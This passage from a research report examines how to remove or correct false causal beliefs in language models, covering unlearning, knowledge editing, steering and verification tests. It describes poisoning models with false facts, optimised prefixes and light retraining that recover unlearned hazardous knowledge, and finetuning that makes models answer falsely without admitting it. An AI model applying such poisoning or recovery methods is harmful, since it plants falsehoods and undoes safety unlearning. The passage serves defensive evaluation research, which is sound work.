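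The detection figures look too high. For one model, BART-Large, the most influential fifth of the data contained 81% of the factually altered summaries, but reported recall after the consistency check is 90%. The check only examined that fifth, so it couldn't have found more than 81% of the total. The 90% probably refers to the altered summaries that reached the check, which would put overall recall at about 73%. In a test that spread the altered summaries across high, medium and low influence, reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

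An ordinary rumour would be harder to find because hundreds of posts may repeat it, and each may have little influence of its own. A summary can also be checked against its source document, but a post about copper bracelets has no such source, so the developer needs outside evidence about what causes migraines.

### Unlearning or training on the true account

NPO is direct preference optimisation (DPO) without the preferred answer. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Dropping the preferred answer makes sense for private data, but a developer correcting a false causal claim often has a preferred answer and could keep it in the training. In the TOFU experiments, the preferred answer for DPO was a response such as "I don't know", and models trained this way began to give such responses to common-sense questions too. None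 of those experiments used a true account as the preferred answer.

Training on a true account is the natural choice when a repair must replace the claimed cause or reverse the direction of causation, because unlearning can't teach the model the real cause or the right direction. The ice cream case also calls for this training. Unlearning may be enough if bracelets and migraines are unrelated and the model's other knowledge leads it to the right answer once the rumour is gone.

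The results of Joshi, Slocum, Li and their colleagues suggest that the true account should explicitly deny the claim, explain the error, and appear in varied documents. Repeating one denial in the same few wordings would mostly pair "copper bracelets" with "migraines" again.

Training on true text also has drawbacks. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on true or false statements about capital cities, and separately about the spleen. Training on the true statements alone lowered its MMLU score by about 4 points for capitals and 8 for the spleen. In their game, retraining on true statements restored the right answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

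Further training could also cause misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers intended. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that this can happen when a model is finetuned on statements it believes to be false. A true correction could have the same effect on a model that firmly believes a false claim, because the model would take the correction to be false. The paper's experiments trained models on false outcomes of recent events, and the version that caused misalignment instructed the model to answer according to the false outcome without admitting that it was false. An honest correction with evidence may well carry less risk, but a developer should check for misalignment when the model holds the false belief firmly.

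Unlearning fits best when a claim has lost its support and no better-supported claim has replaced it. For example, a journal might retract a paper that found a link between bracelets and migraines after learning that the data were unreliable. The retraction doesn't show that there is no link, so training a model to deny it would replace one unsupported claim with another. The developer could instead make the model less confident in the link and train it on the fact that the journal retracted the paper.

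## Suppression without removal

A model that has stopped saying that copper bracelets cause migraines may still encode the claim. In the SciUnlearn tests, models failed the questions used in unlearning but could often still answer other questions about the same claims.

Retraining from scratch would give the most direct comparison, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this infeasible for modern language models, so researchers use indirect tests. Three of these help distinguish suppression from removal by checking whether a probe can still detect the claim in the model's activations, whether a different wording brings it back, and whether a little training restores it. Each test can also falsely indicate that the claim remains after it has been removed.

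### Reading the claim with a probe

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri showed in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (September 2026) how a network can stop outputting information it still contains. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers, then reconstruct the features, so several features had to share the same space. In the clearest case, two features, A and B, lay at opposite ends of one axis.

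A version with a single compressed number h shows the idea:

h = x_B − x_A

output_B = ReLU(h + b), output_A = ReLU(−h)

Here x_A and x_B are the sizes of the two features, between 0 and 1, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With b = 0, an input with x_A = 0 and x_B = 0.5 gives a B output of 0.5. If training lowers b to −2, the B output is zero for every input, but h is still 0.5 for the input above, and setting b back to 0 restores the output. Deleting h would permanently remove B, but it would also remove A.

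Samanta and colleagues tested this on 100 networks with A and B at opposite ends of an axis. They scored the B output by AUROC, the chance that it is higher for a random input with B than for a random input without B, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppression lowered the score to 0.505, and restoring the single number b raised it to 0.815. Recovery was partial. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected B in only 35.5% of inputs that contained it.

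A larger output doesn't always mean that the feature has come back. Replacing ReLU(h + b) with the absolute value |h + b| also makes the B output positive again. With b = −2, this gives 1.5 when only B is present at 0.5, but 2.5 when only A is. In the 100 networks, this replacement scored 0.159, far worse than guessing. Similarly, a change that makes a repaired model output "migraines" after every possible cause hasn't recovered the claim about bracelets.

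These networks kept the information partly because Samanta and colleagues had frozen the weights that do the compressing. When they let those weights train as fast as the others, restoring b no longer worked, and the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.867 to 0.511. But a more flexible probe built from decision trees still had an AUROC of 0.722, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a claim is gone. The remaining information was fragile, since a little noise in the activations reduced the tree probe's AUROC to 0.502.

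Training only the 15 other outputs weakened B almost as much, because B's signal interfered with those outputs without helping to predict them. A false causal claim may not fade in this way, since it is usually related to other things the model has to predict.

The paper also includes a small transformer with two layers and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Samanta and colleagues trained it on sequences of type A, type B or neither, then trained it to stop predicting token B. The token's average probability fell to about 0.003, but probes still identified both types of sequence with 97.6% accuracy.

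This result is weaker than it looks. Suppression changed only the final weights, which turn activations into token probabilities. The probes read the first layer, which was frozen, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen. The program also continued only with runs in which probe accuracy exceeded 90%, so the 15 reported runs are not a fair sample. There are no saved checkpoints to re-examine. Changing the output bias raised the probability of B only from 0.0031 to 0.0035, and the arithmetic guaranteed some increase. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to cases where developers make large models unlearn facts.

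The transformer also shows that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, since the final weights had learned to ignore it. With the bracelet claim, a probe might pick up the model's harmless knowledge that the rumour exists. An investigator can test whether the model uses what the probe found by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing if the model's advice changes. If it doesn't, the probe has probably found something other than a belief that affects the advice, although the model could also hold the claim in a form that the probe misses.

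### Bringing the claim back with another wording

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term superficial editing for edits that hold on ordinary prompts but fail on others. In the paper's example, an edit to Llama 3 8B changed the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model gave the new answer to "The President of the United States is", but returned to the old one when the prompt began with a question about whether Joe Biden was the president.

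The prefix was a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question containing the old answer. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B then gave the old answer. PMET is a variant of MEMIT.

| Editing method | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
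| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Without a prefix, all four methods made the new answer the more probable one in at least 94.9% of cases.

The rates don't measure how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which a prefix had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND return to its old answer. But PMET and AlphaEdit, which they didn't use to select the cases, did worst after a Wikipedia summary.

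The prefixes also contain the old answer, so the model may be copying it. Xie and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads in the later layers. Each attention layer has several heads, which carry different information between positions. Switching off the most important heads in the ROME-edited model lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%. Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge, but switching off heads that merely copy words from the prompt could produce the same result. Testing a prefix that names a third, unrelated answer would help to separate the two explanations.

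Prompts written by an optimiser are even harder to interpret. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an attack that puts 100 optimised tokens before each question in a biology test. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the prefix can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. At two bits each, the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions take up about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The prefix could therefore contain every answer that the attack seemed to recover. However, the attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so the estimate shows only that the prefix had enough capacity to hold the answers.

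Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test itself until it overfitted, then used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a prefix. The same prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have supplied answers, as they suspect, or helped the model use biology it had already learned.

They recommend tests that add as little information as possible. One is the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. A high ratio means that most of the text came from the model. The ratio suits a long memorised passage better than a four-word claim. A simple test for the bracelet claim is to ask both the model and one that never learned the claim what somebody with migraines should avoid wearing, without mentioning copper or bracelets.

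#### Unlearning a whole narrative

In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) built a test called LENS to see whether unlearning a story about who or what is to blame carries over to new contexts. One of their two narratives is the causal claim that NATO's expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine. The other is that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it when convenient.

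They asked four models of about 12 billion parameters direct questions about each narrative and collected the answers that endorsed it. They then used four unlearning methods, including gradient difference and NPO, to make those answers less probable, without training the models on any other explanation. LENS tests the result with direct questions, questions that attribute the narrative to commentators, and requests to compare the narrative with another explanation.

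The table pools the results across models and languages. "Removed" is the proportional drop in the number of endorsing answers, and "broken" is the share of all answers that became empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable.

| Type of prompt | NATO: removed | NATO: broken | Taiwan: removed | Taiwan: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.3% | 13.6% | 77.3% | 3.5% |
| Attributed to others | 66.4% | 12.4% | 68.1% | 1.5% |
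| Comparison | 69.8% | 8.1% | 58.1% | 2.0% |

A broken answer can't endorse a false claim, so breaking the model also raises the share of endorsements removed. Makovska and Fletcher therefore chose when to stop training using the score s(1 − g)², where s is the share of endorsements removed and g is the share of answers broken. Removing 75% of endorsements while breaking 10% of answers scores 0.75 × 0.9² ≈ 0.61. The best stopping points usually came partway through training, after endorsements had fallen but before many answers were broken.

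Unlearning direct answers also clearly affected the other prompts, and it transferred better than it did in OLMo on scientific claims. But some failures don't show up in the averages. When Qwen answered in Traditional Chinese, all four methods increased its endorsements of the Taiwan narrative, from 64 of 150 answers to between 88 and 103. In one English run on the NATO narrative, the model TAIDE-Gemma lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, but the average token in the answers it was supposed to keep became about 240 times less probable.

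The labels are also noisy. They came from an automatic classifier, and in a hand-labelled sample, about a quarter of the answers it flagged as endorsing a narrative were not clear endorsements.

Another test replaced the names with letters, so that an alliance A expands towards B and somebody attacks C. The unlearned models sometimes filled in the real countries and retold the narrative. Such answers were very rare, rising from 0 to 43 of 27,720 for NATO and from 40 to 68 for Taiwan, but a test that used only the real names would have missed them.

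Some of the apparent successes would be errors in a health assistant. When asked to summarise how some sources link the war to NATO's expansion, one unlearned model answered that Russian aggression caused the war, not NATO. This rejects the narrative but doesn't answer the question. If a user asks why some people blame copper bracelets for their migraines, the assistant should describe the rumour and correct it. A test that uses reworded questions therefore shouldn't treat an accurate description of the claim as a sign that the claim has returned.

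### Restoring the claim with a little training

Retraining can give the clearest evidence of suppression. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that made the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr unlearn hazardous biology. Its accuracy on a four-option test fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to guessing. Training it on five examples of text it was not meant to unlearn brought accuracy back to 62.4%. Five examples can't teach the answers to a broad biology test, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

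The same kind of result is harder to interpret when there are more training examples. Feng and colleagues finetuned Phi-1.5, a small model that predates the TOFU benchmark, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved significantly on questions about other invented authors, whom it could never have read about. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. The same improvement in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

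Models also usually relearned a claim from fewer examples when the training text had the same format as the text used in unlearning. An investigator who doesn't know which format the developer used could therefore choose a different one and wrongly conclude that the claim is gone.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the retraining text give no direct information about the test questions. This rules out posts that repeat the bracelet rumour, since they could teach it to any model. The investigator could instead train the repaired model on posts about magnetic wristbands and headaches, and give the same training to a model that never learned the bracelet claim. If only the repaired model then produces the claim, the claim was probably still there, but if both models do, the training taught it. When a researcher has injected the claim, the model from before the injection can be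 used for comparison.

### Suppressing a claim while the model runs

A developer can also leave the weights alone and suppress a claim each time somebody uses the model.

The simplest method is an instruction in the system prompt, such as "There is no good evidence that copper bracelets cause migraines, so do not list them as a cause." An explanation in the prompt worked this way in the bushfire experiment. A system can also retrieve a correction from a database and add it to the prompt. This keeps the prompt short when there are many false claims to correct, but it fails if the search doesn't return the note on bracelets for a question about headaches. The database must also be reliable, because the models that Slocum and colleagues tested were about as likely to follow false search results as true ones.

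Other methods change the activations. Steering adds a vector to them, for example one that points from false statements towards true ones. Damping weakens or switches off particular attention heads. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches on questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). Llama 2 13B correctly answered every direct question about the study's films, but only 24.3% of the questions with a false premise about them.

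To find the heads responsible, Yuan and colleagues replaced the false detail with a placeholder and recorded each head's output. They then reran the original question, swapping in one head's recorded output at a time and holding the others fixed, to see which swaps made the correct answer more probable. A few heads in the early layers had much larger effects than the rest. The researchers switched these heads off at the tokens of the false detail. There were five in the 7-billion-parameter model and 15 or 20 in the larger one, at most about 1% of the total. In the table, ITI and RepE are two steering methods.

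| Accuracy on false-premise questions | 7B, prizes | 7B, films | 13B, prizes | 13B, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.4% | 46.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Steering with ITI | 23.2% | 39.8% | 5.8% | 37.5% |
| Steering with RepE | 20.9% | 44.7% | 23.6% | 33.6% |
| Heads switched off | 38.6% | 77.7% | 24.3% | 59.0% |

Switching off heads worked best on average, although on prize questions it barely beat RepE in the larger model. An answer counted as correct if it contained the true detail, even if it didn't challenge the premise. Heads chosen using prize questions worked about as well on films in the smaller model. In the larger model, accuracy ranged from 38% to 63% depending on which prize questions the researchers used to choose the heads.

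*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a replication study, explains why interventions on attention heads can backfire. The researchers gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model answered correctly in 412 of 10,000 cases. Earlier work had identified heads that favour the fact over the false statement. Multiplying the attention from two of these heads to the false word by 10 raised the number of correct answers to 5,274, but multiplying it by 100 left only 70.

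These heads might respond specifically to falsehoods, or they might suppress the repetition of anything in the prompt. To test this, the researchers replaced the false statement with the true one. Strengthening the heads now reduced the share of correct answers to below 70% in both GPT-2 and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Pythia's wrong answers were mostly filler words such as "the" or "also". The heads therefore suppress copying in general, including of correct facts.

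Much of GPT-2's improvement also came from easy cases, where the right answer was part of the subject's name. At the tenfold setting, it answered correctly in 71% of these cases and 23% of the others. Some heads in Pythia favoured the fact for one category of answer and the false statement for another. The categories were mainly places, languages and organisations, so nobody knows which of the two these heads would favour on a question about causes.

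Using either head intervention on a false causal association has a more basic problem: it could make the model ignore the correction. Both interventions make a model rely less on the prompt and more on what it learned in training, which helps when the user is wrong and the model is right. In the bracelet model, though, the false claim is in the weights and the correction is in the prompt. Head interventions make more sense after the weights are repaired, to stop users from persuading the model to accept the old claim again.

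### When suppression is enough

The most obvious advantage of suppression is that it takes less work. Makovska and Fletcher's main comparison needed 104 training runs, one for each combination of method, model, language and narrative, and each run produced up to 26 checkpoints to test. A company could add a sentence about bracelets to its system prompt in a minute and test it the same day.

Suppression is also easy to undo. If a journal is still investigating a paper that linked bracelets to migraines, a company can tell its model not to rely on the paper, then delete the instruction if the result holds up. Anyone with access to the prompt can read the instruction and compare the model's answers with and without it. A steering vector or a list of damped attention heads is harder to understand but just as easy to switch off.

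Suppression can also do less damage than removal. In Samanta and colleagues' networks, removing the direction for B from the compressed representation raised the average error on A from 0.020 to 0.046, while scaling down the B output left it unchanged. If a model stores the false claim about ice cream and drownings along nearly the same direction as the true correlation between them, correcting the answer may be safer than erasing the direction.

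These advantages matter most when a company runs the model itself, controls every prompt and needs to stop a claim that appears mainly in direct answers. They matter much less once the company releases the weights, because users can drop the instruction and other developers can finetune the model. An instruction about the causes of migraines may also have no effect on a task where no one asks about those causes, and models often leave false premises uncorrected during routine tasks. Similarly, a filter that blocks only the sentence "copper bracelets cause migraines" would let through a plan for a headache study that includes bracelets.

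## What a verification suite has to test

After repairing the bracelet model, a developer still has to show that the repair worked. The natural first test is a direct question, such as whether copper bracelets cause migraines. A verification suite also has to test what follows from the claim, because a model can answer the direct question correctly and still give bad advice. Most of the experiments that show which tests matter used simple facts, such as those about capital cities and relatives, so applying their results to causal claims is again an inference.

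### What editing benchmarks measure

CounterFact, the benchmark that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to write into a model. The success score is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on reworded prompts. The specificity score measures how often neighbouring subjects, which share the old object, keep it after the edit. For example, after an edit that changes one French speaker's native language to English, the model should still give French as Montesquieu's native language. By this definition, the bracelet claim's neighbours are the real causes of migraines.

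The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores a, b and c, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so one low score pulls it down sharply. When Meng and colleagues finetuned GPT-J on new facts, it scored 100% for success, 96.6% for paraphrases and 10.3% for specificity. The ordinary average is 69%, but the harmonic mean is 25.5%.

Specificity scores depend heavily on which other facts the test covers. An older benchmark, zsRE, pairs each edit with a random unrelated fact. Finetuning GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on those facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but roughly halved the specificity score on CounterFact. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the CounterFact test stricter by putting the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt. For the bracelet claim, the prompt might be "Copper bracelets cause stains. Flickering lights cause". An unedited model might also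 copy "stains" here, so the test has to be run on both models for comparison.

These scores leave out the consequences of an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test them. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then also list Prince as the new sibling's sibling. It should be able to give the professions of Prince's siblings, name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince), and answer the same questions when they use his full name. His other siblings and his mother should stay the same. The test on other siblings is the most relevant to causal claims, because an effect can have many causes and a repair should change only one of them.

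Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew, yet average accuracy was only 38% to 66%. In a sample of failures after ROME edits, the model had kept the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it gave another wrong answer or wrote that the answer was unknown. A suite that searches only for the old claim would miss most failures of this kind.

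*MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether a model applies an edit throughout a chain of facts. After an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer to who the prime minister's spouse is. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 questions in a commonly used subset of the benchmark had wrong reference answers once all the edits were applied, because an edit for one question could change the answer to another. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a repaired version of the benchmark. A suite for several causal claims could contain the same mistake. If a developer corrects one claim about bracelets and another about flickering lights, the right answer to "Why do the staff get headaches?" may depend on both corrections.

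It also helps to score each step of a chain separately. For GPT-J, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports one score for the edited step, one for the unedited step and one for the whole question. In the bracelet case, the steps might be whether the thing on Anna's wrist is a copper bracelet and whether copper bracelets cause migraines. If the model gets both steps right but its advice to Anna is still to take the bracelet off, it has failed to combine them.

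### Grading what the model writes

Many editing tests never let the model write a full answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, evaluated six editing methods on three models, first with the usual scoring and then by letting the models write freely and having another language model grade the answers. On CounterFact, average success fell from 96.5% to 55.7%. On QAEdit, a new set of ordinary questions that the models had originally got wrong, it fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. (The abstract's figure of 38.5% is for Llama 2 7B alone.)

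Two shortcuts explain most of the difference. One is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct answer so far and the model predicts only the next token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model gets credit for "Röntgen" after the test has supplied "Wilhelm Conrad", even if it would have begun with a different name. The other is cutting the model's answer to the length of the correct one. In response to a question about April Fools' Day, an edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when it should have answered "April 1st". The usual scoring would keep only "April 1st" and count the answer as correct.

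For ROME edits in Llama 3 8B, cutting answers short raised the success rate more than teacher forcing did. Dropping teacher forcing lowered success from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the model write until it stopped by itself lowered success from 95.4% to 47.8%, or from 78.3% to 55.6% when the prompt included task instructions.

Behind these averages, success rates varied widely between methods. On QAEdit with Llama 2, ROME still succeeded 58.5% of the time, while GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, succeeded 1.2% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME's success rate was only 0.1% in all three models. Anyone correcting a long list of false causal claims should therefore test the model again after the last correction, including on the first claims in the list.

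Causal claims are easy to misgrade if the test cuts answers short or searches for keywords. A repaired model might write that copper bracelets cause "stains, and migraines in people who are sensitive to copper". Cutting the answer off after "stains" would hide the false claim about migraines and make the repair look successful. Searching for the word "migraines" would also flag correct denials, because they contain the same word. Either a person has to read the whole answer, or a language model has to grade it and a person has to check a sample of the grades.

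### Guess the Capital

A verification suite has to test decisions as well as answers, because a false claim does most of its harm through decisions. In October 2026, Tian and Rizoiu published a game, Guess the Capital, that measures how much a false fact affects a decision. They trained a clean and a poisoned version of each of eight models on text that differed only in the capitals it gave for the target countries. The poisoned text contained statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" where the clean text gave the true capital. They used 1,000 of these statements for each target country and repeated the training with five random seeds.

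The game uses a board of eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model isn't shown the board. It answers seven questions from memory about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule turns the seven answers into a choice of city, so different choices on the same board must come from different answers.

The rule works like an error-correcting code. Each city has a codeword of seven digits, and digit j is 1 if question j names that city. The rule picks the city whose codeword differs from the model's answers in the fewest places. Any two codewords differ in exactly four places, so if the model makes one mistake, its answers differ from the true capital's codeword in one place and from every other codeword in at least three, and the rule still picks the true capital. The rule can pick a false capital over the true one only if the model's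 answers match the false capital's codeword on at least three of the four questions where the two codewords differ, or on two of them if the tie-break favors the false capital.

Some models favour the word "true" whatever the question. To cancel this out, Tian and Rizoiu also asked each question about the other four cities on the board and computed

p = σ( ½ [ ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′) ] )

Here S is the named group, S′ is the other group, and ℓ is the log probability of "true" minus that of "false". The answer counts as yes if p is at least one half.

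The direct probes compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals as endings to a sentence about the country. The table shows averages over the five seeds.

| Model | Direct probes favouring the false capital, after poisoning | False capital chosen in the game, clean → poisoned | True capital chosen in the game, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
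| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

In direct probes, the poisoned models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some of these increases are small compared with the variation between seeds. For Qwen3.5 9B, the poisoned models made false choices 2.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

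The error correction hides some of the effect of the false facts, but most of the gap appears earlier. When completing a sentence, the smallest model preferred the false capital in 100% of cases with two cities to choose from and in 94.5% with eight. On a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false one on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. The change from completing a sentence to judging a group of cities therefore accounts for much of the drop. The false fact was also most likely to show up in the direct probes because the training text consisted of similar sentences.

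The game detected damage that a search for the false capital would miss. In Gemma 2 9B, choices of the true capital fell by 26.4 points, while choices of the false one rose by only 10.3. The other errors were choices of cities that were neither. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the combined answers can be closest to a third city's codeword. Similarly, a model with a half-corrected bracelet claim might blame the migraines on something nobody suggested.

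#### Passing the probe with a changed decision

Some false facts affected the game even though the direct probe missed them. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. Those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which poisoning changed a correct choice to the false capital in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 12 of 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When Tian and Rizoiu compared two clean models on the same facts, they found an average of only 3 and 1.5 such changes.

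The probe missed these effects because it only recorded which capital was more probable. In the smaller model, training moved the average log-probability margin for the 15 passing facts from −18.4 to −0.15 per token. Per token, the false capital went from about a hundred-millionth as probable as the true one to 86% as probable. A suite should therefore record the size of the margin as well as which answer is more probable.

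The wording of a question can also change the test result. Tian and Rizoiu trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on false capitals for 12 countries. When they asked it for each capital, it replied with only the false city once, and counting full sentences as well brought the false answers to six. When they asked for a factual sentence instead, it stated the false capital 11 times. Qwen2.5 1.5B showed the opposite pattern, giving 11 false answers when asked for the city and 12 true ones when asked to describe it in a sentence.

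Asking for an intermediate step sometimes brings out a false fact. One poisoned model gave the Chilean peso when asked for the currency of Chile's capital. When told to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 questions of this kind to three poisoned models, the answer matched the false city 63 times when the model named the capital first and once when it didn't. When asked only for the currency, the model may recall it without using the capital, so a right answer doesn't show that it would name the right capital. This is a reason to test the bracelet claim by asking for likely causes before advice.

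### Decisions after retraining on the truth

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether training on the truth repairs decisions. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on text in which false statements replaced all the true ones about 11 capitals. They then retrained the model on the true statements for 2,048 updates and gave a clean model the same retraining. They did this three times, each with a different set of capitals.

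The previously poisoned models now preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of factual comparisons. In the game, they chose it on 10.8% of boards, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from picking cities at random. After identical retraining, the clean models chose it on 88.4% of boards.

Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a failure to restore the decisions, but the figures in their appendix suggest that the corrective retraining did most of the damage. Before it, the poisoned models still chose the right city on 81% to 94% of boards. Afterwards, they had largely lost the ability to answer the game's questions, answering "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. They were not acting on the old falsehoods, since they chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards.

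Any further training might have had this effect, so the researchers also continued training both kinds of model on text that didn't mention the target countries, which they call replay. If G is accuracy in the game, the effect specific to correcting a poisoned model is

Δ = (G_poisoned,corrected − G_poisoned,replayed) − (G_clean,corrected − G_clean,replayed)

The first bracket measures how much correction harms a poisoned model, and subtracting the second removes the harm that correction does to a clean one. In the three runs, Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points.

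This evidence is strong, but only for the very few models it covers. Tian and Rizoiu started with nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact. They dropped six because the models couldn't play the game well enough before poisoning. In two of the other three, some clean models also did badly after further training, so the results can't separate the effect of poisoning from that of training in general. The finding therefore rests on one small model, one kind of fact and three runs.

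In the version where the poisoned text kept 465 true statements about each target country alongside 1,000 false ones, the models retained most of their ability to decide after retraining on the truth. Game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the effect of correction relative to replay was positive in some runs and negative in others. An ordinary rumour about bracelets is probably closer to this version, since a large corpus also contains plenty of accurate text about migraines. The corrected and clean models both preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, but the median margin was about 5 in the corrected models and 13 to 17 in the clean ones.

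### False premises in routine tasks

Users will sometimes bring up the bracelet claim themselves, often in the middle of a task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 requests that contained a false premise. One was for the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, but the car launched in 2012. The models received each request by itself and then in up to ten longer versions, which added details such as the user's job, a word limit and an instruction to leave out extra explanations.

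When the request came by itself, the models corrected between 80% and 99% of the premises. Each model then failed to correct some of those same premises in at least one longer version, from 19.3% of them for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1. The rate was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 81% and 84% for Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3.5 9B went along with 43.9% of the premises about false causes, close to its overall rate of 46.0%, so causal claims were about as hard for it as the premises in general.

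The counting rule makes these rates high, because a model fails a premise if it fails on even one of ten attempts. A model that fails on 20% of attempts would fail at least once for 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of premises, if the attempts were independent. In a separate test that added all the task details at once, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%. Some of the longer requests also told the model to skip disclaimers, so a model that didn't point out the false premise was partly following instructions.

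Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the error but don't act on it. The stronger evidence for this is that the same models corrected the same premises when there was no task to do. Chen and colleagues point out that the activations for the false words were almost identical with and without the task, but that is weak evidence, because the same words would probably produce similar activations whether or not the model had recognised the error.

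When reminded to check facts, Qwen3.5 9B corrected only 20.5% of the 134 premises it had previously left uncorrected. Steering its activations towards correction raised the share to 58.2%, but its accuracy on a general reasoning test fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

A test of the bracelet model could use a request such as "I'm a pharmacist writing a leaflet. Explain in 50 words why copper bracelets cause migraines. No extra comments, please." If the repaired model writes the explanation, the false claim may have survived the repair. But a model that never learned the claim might write it too, so the result means little unless such a model is given the same request.

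### A suite for the bracelet claim

The right answers depend on what is actually true about bracelets and migraines. Suppose that it is the story of the shop, where many of the staff wear copper bracelets and flickering lights give them migraines. Some invented numbers make the predictions exact. In a town of 1,000 people, 100 work in the shop and 80 of them wear bracelets. Of the other 900, 90 wear bracelets. Migraines affect 30% of the people who work under the lights and 10% of everyone else, and the bracelets have no effect. Then

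P(migraine | bracelet) = (0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 90) / 170 ≈ 19%

P(migraine | no bracelet) = (0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 810) / 830 ≈ 10%

P(migraine | do(bracelet)) = P(migraine | do(no bracelet)) = (0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 900) / 1,000 = 12%

Here, "do" means making everyone in the town wear a bracelet or making everyone take theirs off. Bracelet wearers get almost twice as many migraines as other people, but banning bracelets would prevent none. A good repair has to leave the model with both facts.

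| Test | Example | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Do copper bracelets cause migraines? | No |
| Reversed direction | What can cause migraines? | A sensible list without bracelets |
| Intervention | Would the shop's staff get fewer migraines if they took off their bracelets? | No |
| Counterfactual | Anna got a migraine at the shop while wearing her bracelet. Would she have got it without the bracelet? | Yes |
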